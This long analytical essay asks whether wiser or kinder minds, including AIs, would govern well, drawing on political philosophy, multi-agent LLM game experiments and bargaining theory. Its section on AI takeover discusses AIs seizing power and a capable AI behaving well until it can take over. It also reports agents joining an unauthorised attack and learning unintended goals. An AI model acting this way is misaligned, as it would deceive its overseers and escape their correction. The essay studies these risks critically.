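Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement of this problem. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent ruler could understand everything humans have written about justice and use it only to work out which promises would keep its subjects quiet. Education doesn't guarantee good goals in humans either. More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

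Some philosophers, following Kant, think that a fully rational being who recognises a moral reason will also be motivated by it. If they are right, and if there are moral facts to recognise, a sufficiently rational ruler would tend to be a good one. Philosophers who follow Hume reply that beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. But even if the Kantians are right about fully rational beings, a company could build a mind that was superb at planning but had no grasp of moral reasons, and it would still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who expects intelligence to produce good rulers would have to show that no one will build such a mind, or that it won't come to power.

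The orthogonality thesis is that great intelligence can come with bad aims, not that it often will. So we can't assume that a clever ruler would be good, though engineers might still be able to make one that is both.

Greater intelligence would still remove some causes of misrule. The bioethicist John Harris, a persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. This is plausible for faults that depend on false beliefs, as racism partly does. A ruler who understood epidemics would close the right ports, and one who understood statistics would not blame a minority for a run of bad luck. Partiality is different, because a ruler who favours his relatives can use better information to help them more. Whether a more intelligent ruler would want power less depends on the motives its makers gave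 it.

### Angels, devils and constitutions

Another reply to the argument from character is that good institutions can largely make up for a lack of virtue. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He wanted to divide power so that each official's ambition would restrain the others'. Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, so long as they had understanding. Each devil would like to break the law himself, but wants everyone else to keep it. For example, a devil who cheats on his taxes will still vote for tax inspectors, because he wants his neighbours to pay for the roads.

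The campaign against smallpox supports Madison and Kant. Persson and Savulescu use the disease to show how easily people could do harm. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, but humans with ordinary moral psychology eradicated it because they had an organisation that could coordinate them. One of Andersson's readers similarly notes that shared economic interests have helped keep France and Germany at peace.

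Reason, a libertarian magazine, published an objection to this kind of optimism. The fairness of a state's policies depends on who runs it, so we should expect unjust people to run an unjust state. Someone too selfish to help keep the air clean is probably also too selfish to spend evenings studying the candidates' policies on air pollution, since he gets the same government whether or not he studies them.

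Institutions cope better with people's faults when those faults set people against each other. If two officials both want power, each has a motive to expose the other. But if nearly everyone is indifferent to hens, or to people who will live in the year 2300, hardly anyone has a motive to stop others from neglecting them. Institutions are therefore good at checking love of power and many kinds of ignorance but bad at correcting a bias that the whole electorate shares, which is where kinder minds would help most.

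The balance of ambitions also requires rivals of roughly equal strength. Human judges could hardly restrain a post-human executive whose plans they couldn't follow, although other post-humans might. An outside restraint could also be a machine, though somebody would then have to restrain it. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) discusses one such machine, the "God Machine", which would prevent people from carrying out atrocious decisions.

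Wiser and kinder minds would probably still need checks on their power if they governed. Madison wrote that a government of angels would need no external or internal controls, and people who hope for rule by such minds often accept something like this. But even a well-meaning ruler can be mistaken, and its subjects may be the first to notice. They also need some way to tell a good ruler from a bad one that behaves well until its power is secure. Kant rejected even Plato's philosopher-kings, because he thought that having power unavoidably corrupts the free judgement of reason. Designers might one day build a mind that power doesn't corrupt, but people would want to test whether this was true before relying on it, and to keep the means of removing the ruler if it failed the test.

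### Why morally perfect people would still need government

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka thought Madison was wrong both about angels governing humans and about angels governing one another. He died in 1994 before finishing a book on the first subject, but *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka, 1995) covers the second. By a government he means a body that claims the sole right to use force in a society and has enough power to back up the claim. His angels are human beings with ordinary limits of knowledge and reasoning who always do what they believe is right and never believe something because of self-interest.

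Wiser and kinder minds would still disagree, perhaps about the facts, how far a moral principle extends, or how to apply it to a particular case. Their interests can also conflict. Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, gives the example of two neighbours who could each use most of the water in a stream. Neither has done anything wrong or wanted to, but they still need a fair way to divide it.

Many angels would settle such disputes by compromise, but Kavka argues that a morally perfect person need not value agreement above everything else. Suppose one angel sincerely believes that switching off a digital mind is murder, and another believes it is harmless if there is a backup. The first will not accept a compromise in which the second switches off only half as many minds. Kavka compares angels who would always settle to Caspar Milquetoast, a comic-strip character whose main aim in life is to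 avoid quarrels.

He then argues that uncompromising angels would spread, because they get their way against compromisers and newcomers copy those who succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dispute is worth two points and that two compromisers take one point each. An uncompromising angel takes both points from a compromiser. Two uncompromising angels reach a standoff, which is worth half a point to each because the other side hasn't won. An angel then scores higher by refusing to compromise, whoever its opponent is. Eventually every angel refuses, and each gets half a point from disputes that used to give it one.

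Kavka thought this decline was inevitable in a population of these two types, but the decline depends on how bad a standoff is. If each side loses a point in a standoff, the share of uncompromising angels stops growing once it reaches half the population. Kavka also considered "avengers", who compromise only with those who have compromised with them, and accepted that they could come to dominate instead.

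A government would end the standoffs in several ways. Its decisions are final, so an angel who accepts a compromise can expect the other side to keep to it. It can punish those who hold out. And when it is strong enough to defeat any challenge, resistance accomplishes nothing, so an angel can stop resisting without betraying its principles.

Kavka argues that the angels could not avoid the need for government by agreeing in advance to accept an arbitrator's decisions. An angel who values something above keeping promises will, he says, refuse to make the agreement or break it when enough is at stake. If the arbitrator can force the angel to obey, then the arbitrator is effectively a government.

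Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, argue that fully just people would need no state. They point out that baseball players and their teams already use private arbitrators to settle honest disagreements about salaries, and good people should find this easier. They also doubt that someone who tramples on others to get his way counts as morally perfect. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* also argues that good people do the right thing without threats.

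The anarchists' best argument is a dilemma about elections. If two uncompromising parties would accept the result of an election, they could accept the result of a vote held without a state. If they wouldn't, a state only gives them something more valuable to fight over. Kavka could answer that a verdict backed by overwhelming force is different, because someone may obey a verdict that he can't overturn and ignore one that he can. But overwhelming force makes control of the state even more valuable, and the most zealous angels will want that control most. By contrast, Chahboun (2024) argues in *The moral benefits of coercion* that coercive state institutions would be justified even among morally perfect individuals.

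Much of what governments do would still be useful even if nobody needed to be forced to comply. *Angels, Demons, Us* (Lukina, 2026) compares Raz's views with those of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Raz thought a society of angels would need a legislature to choose among reasonable policies, courts to interpret the rules, and a way to compensate the victims of accidents. Even considerate drivers need to know which side of the road to use. Aquinas's angels have no bodies and can't sin, but they differ in understanding, so the higher ones guide the lower.

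Kant thought that even devils could form a state, and that good people would need one too. His reason, as Ripstein (2009) explains in *Force and Freedom*, is that no one is obliged to defer to anyone else's claims or judgements until suitable institutions exist. Better motives alone would not settle whose view should prevail when two honest people disagree. Baxley concludes that even morally autonomous "Kantian angels" would need the state to protect their freedom.

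A post-human society of wise and kind minds could therefore manage with far fewer police officers and prisons than we have. It would still need legislatures and courts, and would have to decide who serves in them. If Kavka is right, it would also need a way to enforce the decisions of these bodies. Caring more about doing right might make some members object more strongly to losing a vote.

### Would an AI usurper be worse than a human one?

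The comparison so far has been with ordinary human minds, but the people who seize power are rarely ordinary. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI takeover with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, calls the paper a rough research note and leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad.

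His first reason is that he expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from it during their lives. AI companies, by contrast, reward their systems for being helpful, honest and harmless. They can also monitor an AI far more closely than a society can monitor a person, and even inspect some of its thinking. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already kinder and more patient than most people.

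But an AI that seized power would be atypical, just as human dictators are. Davidson therefore compares only the AIs and humans that would seize power. People know roughly how much human values vary, but are much less sure what future AIs will value. If AI values are better on average but have a wider possible range, the worst AIs could be worse than the worst humans.

Even if AIs had better values than humans on average, the AIs that seized power could be worse than the humans who did, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents' values are scored on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that both groups follow a normal distribution, or "bell curve", and that only agents scoring below −1 seize power. That cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean in both groups,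 so the usurpers are the worst 15.9 per cent of each. Their average score is about 1.525 standard deviations below their group's mean. The human usurpers therefore average about −1.53, and the AI usurpers average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.05.

Davidson then qualifies this picture, saying that whether an agent seizes power depends more on whether it cooperates, accepts correction, and respects the law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI that sincerely wanted to end suffering might take over to do it, and an AI with worthless goals might stay obedient because it was trained to.

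We can add this to the example by treating willingness to seize power as a separate trait. Let *r* be its correlation with bad values, so *r* is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. If the 15.9 per cent of each group most willing to seize power do so, the human usurpers' values average −1.53*r* and the AI usurpers' values average 1 − 3.05*r*.

| Correlation between power-seeking and bad values | Average AI usurper | Average human usurper | Better usurper |
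|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | AI |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.46 | AI |
| 0.6 | −0.83 | −0.92 | AI, narrowly |
| 0.8 | −1.44 | −1.22 | Human |
| 1 | −2.05 | −1.53 | Human |

The AI usurpers score higher than the human ones as long as *r* is below about 0.66. People can therefore agree about the average AI, the average human and the uncertainty about AI values, and still disagree about which takeover would be worse, because they disagree about what makes an agent seize power. The correlation may also differ between the two groups, and nobody has measured it for either. Davidson suspects that human usurpers tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless, which suggests a high correlation for humans. If the correlation is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the AI usurpers score 0.08 and the human usurpers −1.22. If those correlations are swapped, the human usurpers score −0.46 and the AI usurpers −1.44.

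Davidson also questions his other assumptions. Developers may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks such as programming, where AIs are rewarded for whatever gets the job done. This might give them drives to make progress and save resources rather than to be kind, and an AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans. An AI takeover would also be evidence that attempts to make AI obedient had failed, and attempts to give it good values might have failed too.

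Many readers challenged Davidson when he posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy, and he expected the growing use of training that rewards only outcomes to make it harder. Another reader argued that training can't reveal the goals of a very capable AI, because such an AI would behave well until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goals were. If so, we can infer little about the average in the example from the kindness of present systems, and the goals of a capable AI might be close to random.

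Davidson also expects AIs to care about things that humans can at least understand. One reader objected that systems trained by reward often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as spotting the rulers in medical photographs instead of the tumours. Another replied that a goal can be unintended and still easy to describe in human terms, as that one is. The first reader agreed. He suspected that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to describe, but said he had no strong evidence for this.

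The two sides also disagree about extinction. Hardly any competent human wants everybody dead, and most human desires, including a tyrant's desire for frightened subjects, require other people to exist. An indifferent AI might have no use for anyone. But no human has ever had enough power to do without other people entirely, so we can't learn from history how a person would behave in that position. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI might not be, and some readers thought extinction would be better than life under certain humans. Others answered that survivors of even a terrible tyranny might one day end it. People who agree on what a usurper wants may still disagree about how bad the result would be, and a single scale of good and bad values doesn't show that disagreement.

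One reader imagined getting the benefit of an AI's better character without a takeover by having an AI "guardian" serve as a branch of a world government for a fixed term. Humans could then keep it, replace it or abolish the office. In the discussion that followed, readers added that the guardian should not be able to learn or improve itself while in office, so that power couldn't corrupt it. That would also keep it from learning from its mistakes, and the fixed term would matter only if humans could enforce it.

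The lack of real stakes also weakens the evidence that AIs are kinder than people. In the simulated tests that readers cited, some models seemed at least as altruistic and cooperative as the typical Western human, but they had no money to lose and no use for any they won. One reader expected AI agents to behave much more like humans once they had similar powers and incentives.

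## How have groups of AI agents governed themselves so far?

A group of kind individuals can still be badly run, so we can learn little from tests of single models about how AI systems would govern themselves together. Since 2024, researchers have let groups of AI agents share resources, punish cheats and, more recently, write their own laws. The agents run on large language models, programs that learn mainly by predicting human text, and each agent chooses its moves after reading a description of the game and its history so far. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) counts a group of agents as a society only if its members have their own aims and live under shared rules about what they may do, how to settle conflicts and what happens to violators. This definition excludes agents that merely encounter one another on the open internet.

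### Sharing a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish in one lake. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the agents take 50 tons from a full lake, it refills, but if they take 80, only 40 tons will be there the next month. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish die out. A group succeeds if its fish last twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river.

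Most groups failed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3 per cent of its runs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent, while most of the weaker models used up the resource within two months. These failures look more like mistakes than greed, since even an agent that cared only about its own catch over the year would want the lake to last. Groups did better when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

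Piatti and colleagues then tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, although in some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

### Generosity, punishment and free riders

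Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a game in which agents can't talk and never meet the same partner twice. Twelve agents start with ten units each. In every round a donor decides how much to give a recipient, who receives double that amount. They all grow richer if everyone gives, but each does better in the short run by keeping everything. Donors can see how generous the recipient was to its last partner, so an agent that gives little may receive less later. After twelve rounds the richer half survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

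On average, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o societies became slightly less so, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash societies changed little. But two of the five Claude societies never learned to cooperate. Their first generations had given away 44 and 47 per cent of their holdings on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three that did. The same model under the same rules produced very different societies, perhaps because of a small difference at the start.

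Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. The Claude societies became richer on average with this option, though they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and made themselves poorer.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into its group's common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among the group's members. If all seven are in the same group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, but if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend a token to reward another member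 with one token or punish it by taking three away.

Groups of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that human volunteers gave in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less. One of them, o1-mini, averaged 5.4 tokens, often with the explanation that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. Humans in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only a single run for two of the five reasoning set-ups.

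Agents that reasoned better therefore cooperated more at the lake and less in the token game. This is probably because a clever agent sees both that overfishing will ruin it and that it can benefit from others' contributions without making its own. If so, intelligence helps a group when the problem is its members' mistakes, but not when it is their temptation to free-ride.

Studies of newer models don't show a general trend either. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that none of the six recent models they tested cooperated in one-off dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. But *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all reasoning models, cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one, much as a sensible person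 might. These models behaved more alike than the non-reasoning models in the same study.

### Is it the developer that matters?

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns five points and the other player earns none. Over ten rounds, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated or competed.

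People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-off versions of the game, although playing ten rounds gives more reason to cooperate. The final round is a fairer comparison because nobody can retaliate afterwards. About 10 to 20 per cent of people typically still cooperate in it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, despite cooperating in more than half of its earlier moves. Davidson's impression that current models are kinder than most people therefore fits some models much better than others. Even the Claude result is ambiguous, because Affonso can't rule out that Claude didn't reason about the game's end.

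The differences between developers also change between model versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, though it was 48.4 per cent in the larger GPT-5.4. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over a similar period. The differences seem to reflect each developer's current training methods more than any lasting character. If post-human minds also came in versions, an update that nobody intended as a political change might make their society much less cooperative.

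### Agents under different rules

*CoopEval* also tested whether better rules could make up for selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues let agents sign contracts that paid or charged them according to their moves, or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone could read. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best. Playing many rounds also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. Cooperation under these rules became more common when successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones.

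Without such rules, imitation can have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small current models write strategies for anonymous agents that could not negotiate. Simulated users then copied whichever strategies earned most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. In one of the games, agents have less incentive to contribute as the group grows. The game doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

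In all these games, the experimenters wrote the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own. Five agents share a lake much like GovSim's, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short must draw on its savings, and it starves if they run out. The agents can propose laws in the form of short computer programs, which may cap catches, redistribute wealth or expel a member. A checker tries each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, the game applies it automatically from then on.

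Rehm ran 40 communities in each condition, using eight models from four developers. A community succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled some of its members.

| What the lake could support | Success without self-made laws | Success with self-made laws |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents, with fish to spare | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| All five, with nothing to spare | 5.0% | 5.0% |
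| Too few fish for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. It made almost no difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch eventually fell to 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Across all three versions, laws that visibly expelled a named agent made up 16.9 per cent of proposals, but the agents voted through only 1.6 per cent of them.

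Extended reasoning raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and so did starting with 100 units in the treasury. But all eleven communities that survived through extended reasoning expelled members to do so, while ten of the eleven that survived with a treasury kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the rate to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. These dictators also passed fewer laws than the assemblies did, so the result is little evidence about concentrated power as such.

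The votes depended heavily on presentation. Rehm showed voters several forms of a law that one model had written. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel at once, but 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and the ballot did not name anyone. Two thirds of the voters' explanations of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so most had noticed it. In a related test under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

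Wording affects human voters too, but one sentence probably wouldn't change so many people's minds about giving up their own place. In a society of such agents, whoever worded the ballot might have more power than the voters.

### Order, crime and unanimous votes

In 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company, ran a larger and less controlled simulation, which it describes in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. It created five identical towns of ten agents each and ran each town for up to 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to stay alive, could steal or attack one another, and could change the law by voting.

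According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), the town of Claude agents had no crime and no deaths, and 98 per cent of its 332 votes were in favour of the proposals. The agents in the xAI Grok town committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. The Gemini town recorded 683 crimes but everyone survived, and Gizmodo adds that its agents voted down 27 per cent of proposals. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes but neglected to earn a living, and all of them died within a week. Three agents survived in a mixed-model town, where Claude agents took up theft and intimidation.

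Each town ran only once. Vallinder and Hughes saw five Claude societies diverge under identical conditions, so a single run can't establish how a model governs. The Claude town's lack of crime is also hard to interpret. heise online's *Research simulation* joked that the town had either perfectly sensible laws or something like East Germany's approach to dissent, but the agents might also just have been agreeable. A society whose members approve nearly everything would be slow to notice a bad law, so although the town did well on safety, it didn't show that it could correct a mistake.

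Agents can also cooperate well for a purpose that nobody authorised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined an unauthorised attack in July 2026. Vallinder and Hughes had raised a milder version of this worry, that AI agents might help rival firms fix prices.

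### From these agents to post-humans

These experiments are weak evidence about post-human government. The agents learned from human writing, including textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma and centuries of advice about sharing, so they are hardly an independent sample of non-human minds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn against reading intent or moral reasoning into their agents' behaviour.

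Prompts also shape the agents' behaviour so strongly that it is hard to say what an agent is like apart from them. Even the amount of history in the prompt matters. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 1 per cent of the time with the shortest history, 91 per cent with a somewhat longer one and under 2 per cent with the longest. As in the simulated tests of AI kindness, the agents also have nothing real to lose.

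The experiments leave out much of politics as well. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) observes that earlier designs either gave agents equal powers or imposed institutions from outside, and that none let one agent claim everything left in a shared pool. Rehm's dictators have since partly filled this gap. But the agents in these games are still roughly equal in ability, and they don't rule any humans. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how post-humans would treat people much weaker than themselves.

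Human history has the opposite strengths. It covers monarchies, republics, empires and village assemblies, some of which lasted for centuries, with real lives at stake. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in 1990 how the Swiss village of Törbel had protected its common pasture since 1517 with a rule that nobody could send up more cows in summer than he could feed through the winter. But humans ran all these regimes, so it's hard to tell from history which lessons depend on human nature. Experimenters can keep the rules fixed and change the AI model, although the models they compare all learned from human writing.

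A finding that holds for both people and AI agents deserves more trust than one that holds for only one of them. For example, people in laboratory games cooperate more when they can talk, and so did the agents sharing Piatti's simulated lake. This gives some reason to expect communication to help post-humans manage a shared resource, at least if they are separate agents who could otherwise ruin it by mistake. Results that reverse between one version of a model and the next are a much poorer guide to how minds that nobody has built would behave.

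## Could redesigned minds keep agreements that humans cannot?

Some of the worst failures of government happen between parties who could both have done better by agreeing. A king and his parliament may fight a civil war over taxes they could have split, or a president may refuse to leave office because he expects his successor to jail him. Kinder people might avoid such failures, but so might selfish people who could trust each other's promises. Humans find it hard to make credible promises because nobody can check what another person intends, and people who gain power often change their minds. A mind that runs as software could perhaps let others inspect it and bind itself in advance to some future actions. If so, post-humans might govern themselves better than we do without being any more virtuous.

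### Why rational parties go to war

War destroys things that the winner could have had intact. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders don't avoid war by agreeing beforehand to roughly the settlement it would produce.

Suppose A and B both want a province worth 1, and A would win a war over it with probability 0.6. Fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so it exists whenever war is costly, at least if the prize can be divided and the leaders don't enjoy gambling.

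Rational parties might still fail to settle within the range because each has private information. If A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and B puts its own chance at 70 per cent, A will insist on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Sometimes revealing the truth would also destroy a party's advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew a great deal about Russian weaknesses and had a plan to exploit them, but explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it.

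Rivals might also want something indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so the dispute often becomes one about whether the other side will keep its word.

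The inability to make binding promises can cause a war by itself. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of ten periods, whoever wins a war keeps it to the end, and B is declining, so that A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 now to 0.9 from the second period on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9. If it waits, A will later offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Even if A gives up the whole prize in the first period, that adds only 1, so B gets at most 1.8 by waiting. B therefore attacks, although both sides know the odds and neither likes war.

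Both would do better if A could bind itself to hand over 0.4 in every period:

| | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Peace without a binding promise | At most 1.8 | At least 8.2 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.4 a period | 4.0 | 6.0 |

B knows that if it trusted A, A could keep 0.6 in the first period and 8.2 over the other nine. The speed of the change also matters. If A's chance rose to 0.9 in six steps of 0.05, one per period, A could always offer B enough in the current period to make waiting worthwhile, so they would need no promise.

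A large advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that in a dispute over a single prize, A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A then needs at least 0.65 of the prize to keep the peace, while B will leave it at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each happily shoot the other in the back. People often sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate again with anyone who cheats, but someone killed in a first strike can't respond that way.

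History offers some support for this account. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns doubted that Stalin would stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Fearon also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. Fearon is more cautious, and thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Germany readier to risk war in 1914 but probably didn't cause the war on its own. He also sets aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Binding promises would do little to prevent those wars, because leaders who don't suffer from the fighting gain nothing by avoiding it.

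### Promises that others can read

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a way for selfish players to bind themselves. Each player gives a computer a program that chooses the player's move, and each program can read the other's text.

Suppose that Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma once. As in Affonso's tests, they get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs are identical, so both cooperate. If Ben submitted any other program, such as one that always defects, Ann's would defect and he would get at most one point instead of three. The same is true for Ann, so neither has a reason to switch. They can therefore cooperate without liking each other, expecting to meet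 again or fearing the police.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because an extra space in Ben's copy would make both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that try to prove things about each other's behaviour. These programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, and a defector can't exploit them. A program could also simulate its opponent and respond to what the opponent does in the simulation. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), programs that use simulation need a shared source of random numbers to sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's method can.

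Readable minds could in principle deal with each of Fearon's causes of war. A neutral program could study both sides' war plans and report only the odds, which would have let Japan prove its strength without revealing its strategy. Rival princes could bind themselves to accept a lottery. While it was still weak, A could alter itself so that it no longer wanted more than 0.6 of the prize, and let B check the alteration. The two could also build a successor that weighted A's aims at 60 per cent and B's at 40 per cent, and hand it both their armies. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AI systems might bargain over.

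Copies with the same aims would need fewer promises. If a thousand copies of one mind ran a thousand cities, and all wanted the same things for every city, none would have a motive to cheat another. But identical code doesn't guarantee shared aims, because each copy of a miser would want the money for itself.

Self-alteration would also answer Kavka's worry that his angels would break a promise to obey an arbitrator when enough was at stake, because an angel that had rewritten itself to obey would keep the promise. One could describe this society as having no government or as having one built into every citizen's mind, but in either case its members would have good reason to care who wrote the rules.

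### Trade between people with different values

Binding agreements could also help people who disagree about what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "moral trade". For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

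Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trades could become enormous. For example, if most people wanted their common-sense utopia and a minority wanted to create as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. Similarly, people who cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating them well, as long as good treatment took few resources. This would give some protection to subjects who have no vote, but only if somebody with resources cared about them.

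They expect highly capable AI advisers to find many more of these bargains than people do now, and to negotiate them with little effort. "Iron-clad contracts" would then remove the need for trust. But some disagreements leave little to trade. If two groups each want every reachable star devoted to worshipping their own god, they can hardly do better than divide the stars.

The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests a possible bargain over post-humanity. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and others think it must be radically different. They might agree, for instance, that humans will keep the Solar System and their successors will have everything else. But this is Fearon's problem again, because the successors would soon be strong enough to take the Solar System as well. Humans should accept such a deal only if something would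 still bind the successors once they were that strong.

### Threats and the race to commit

The ability to make believable promises would also make threats more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Among humans, a victim can often hope that the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would leave Alice worse off. If Alice could show that she had altered herself to carry it out even at her own expense, Bob would lose that hope.

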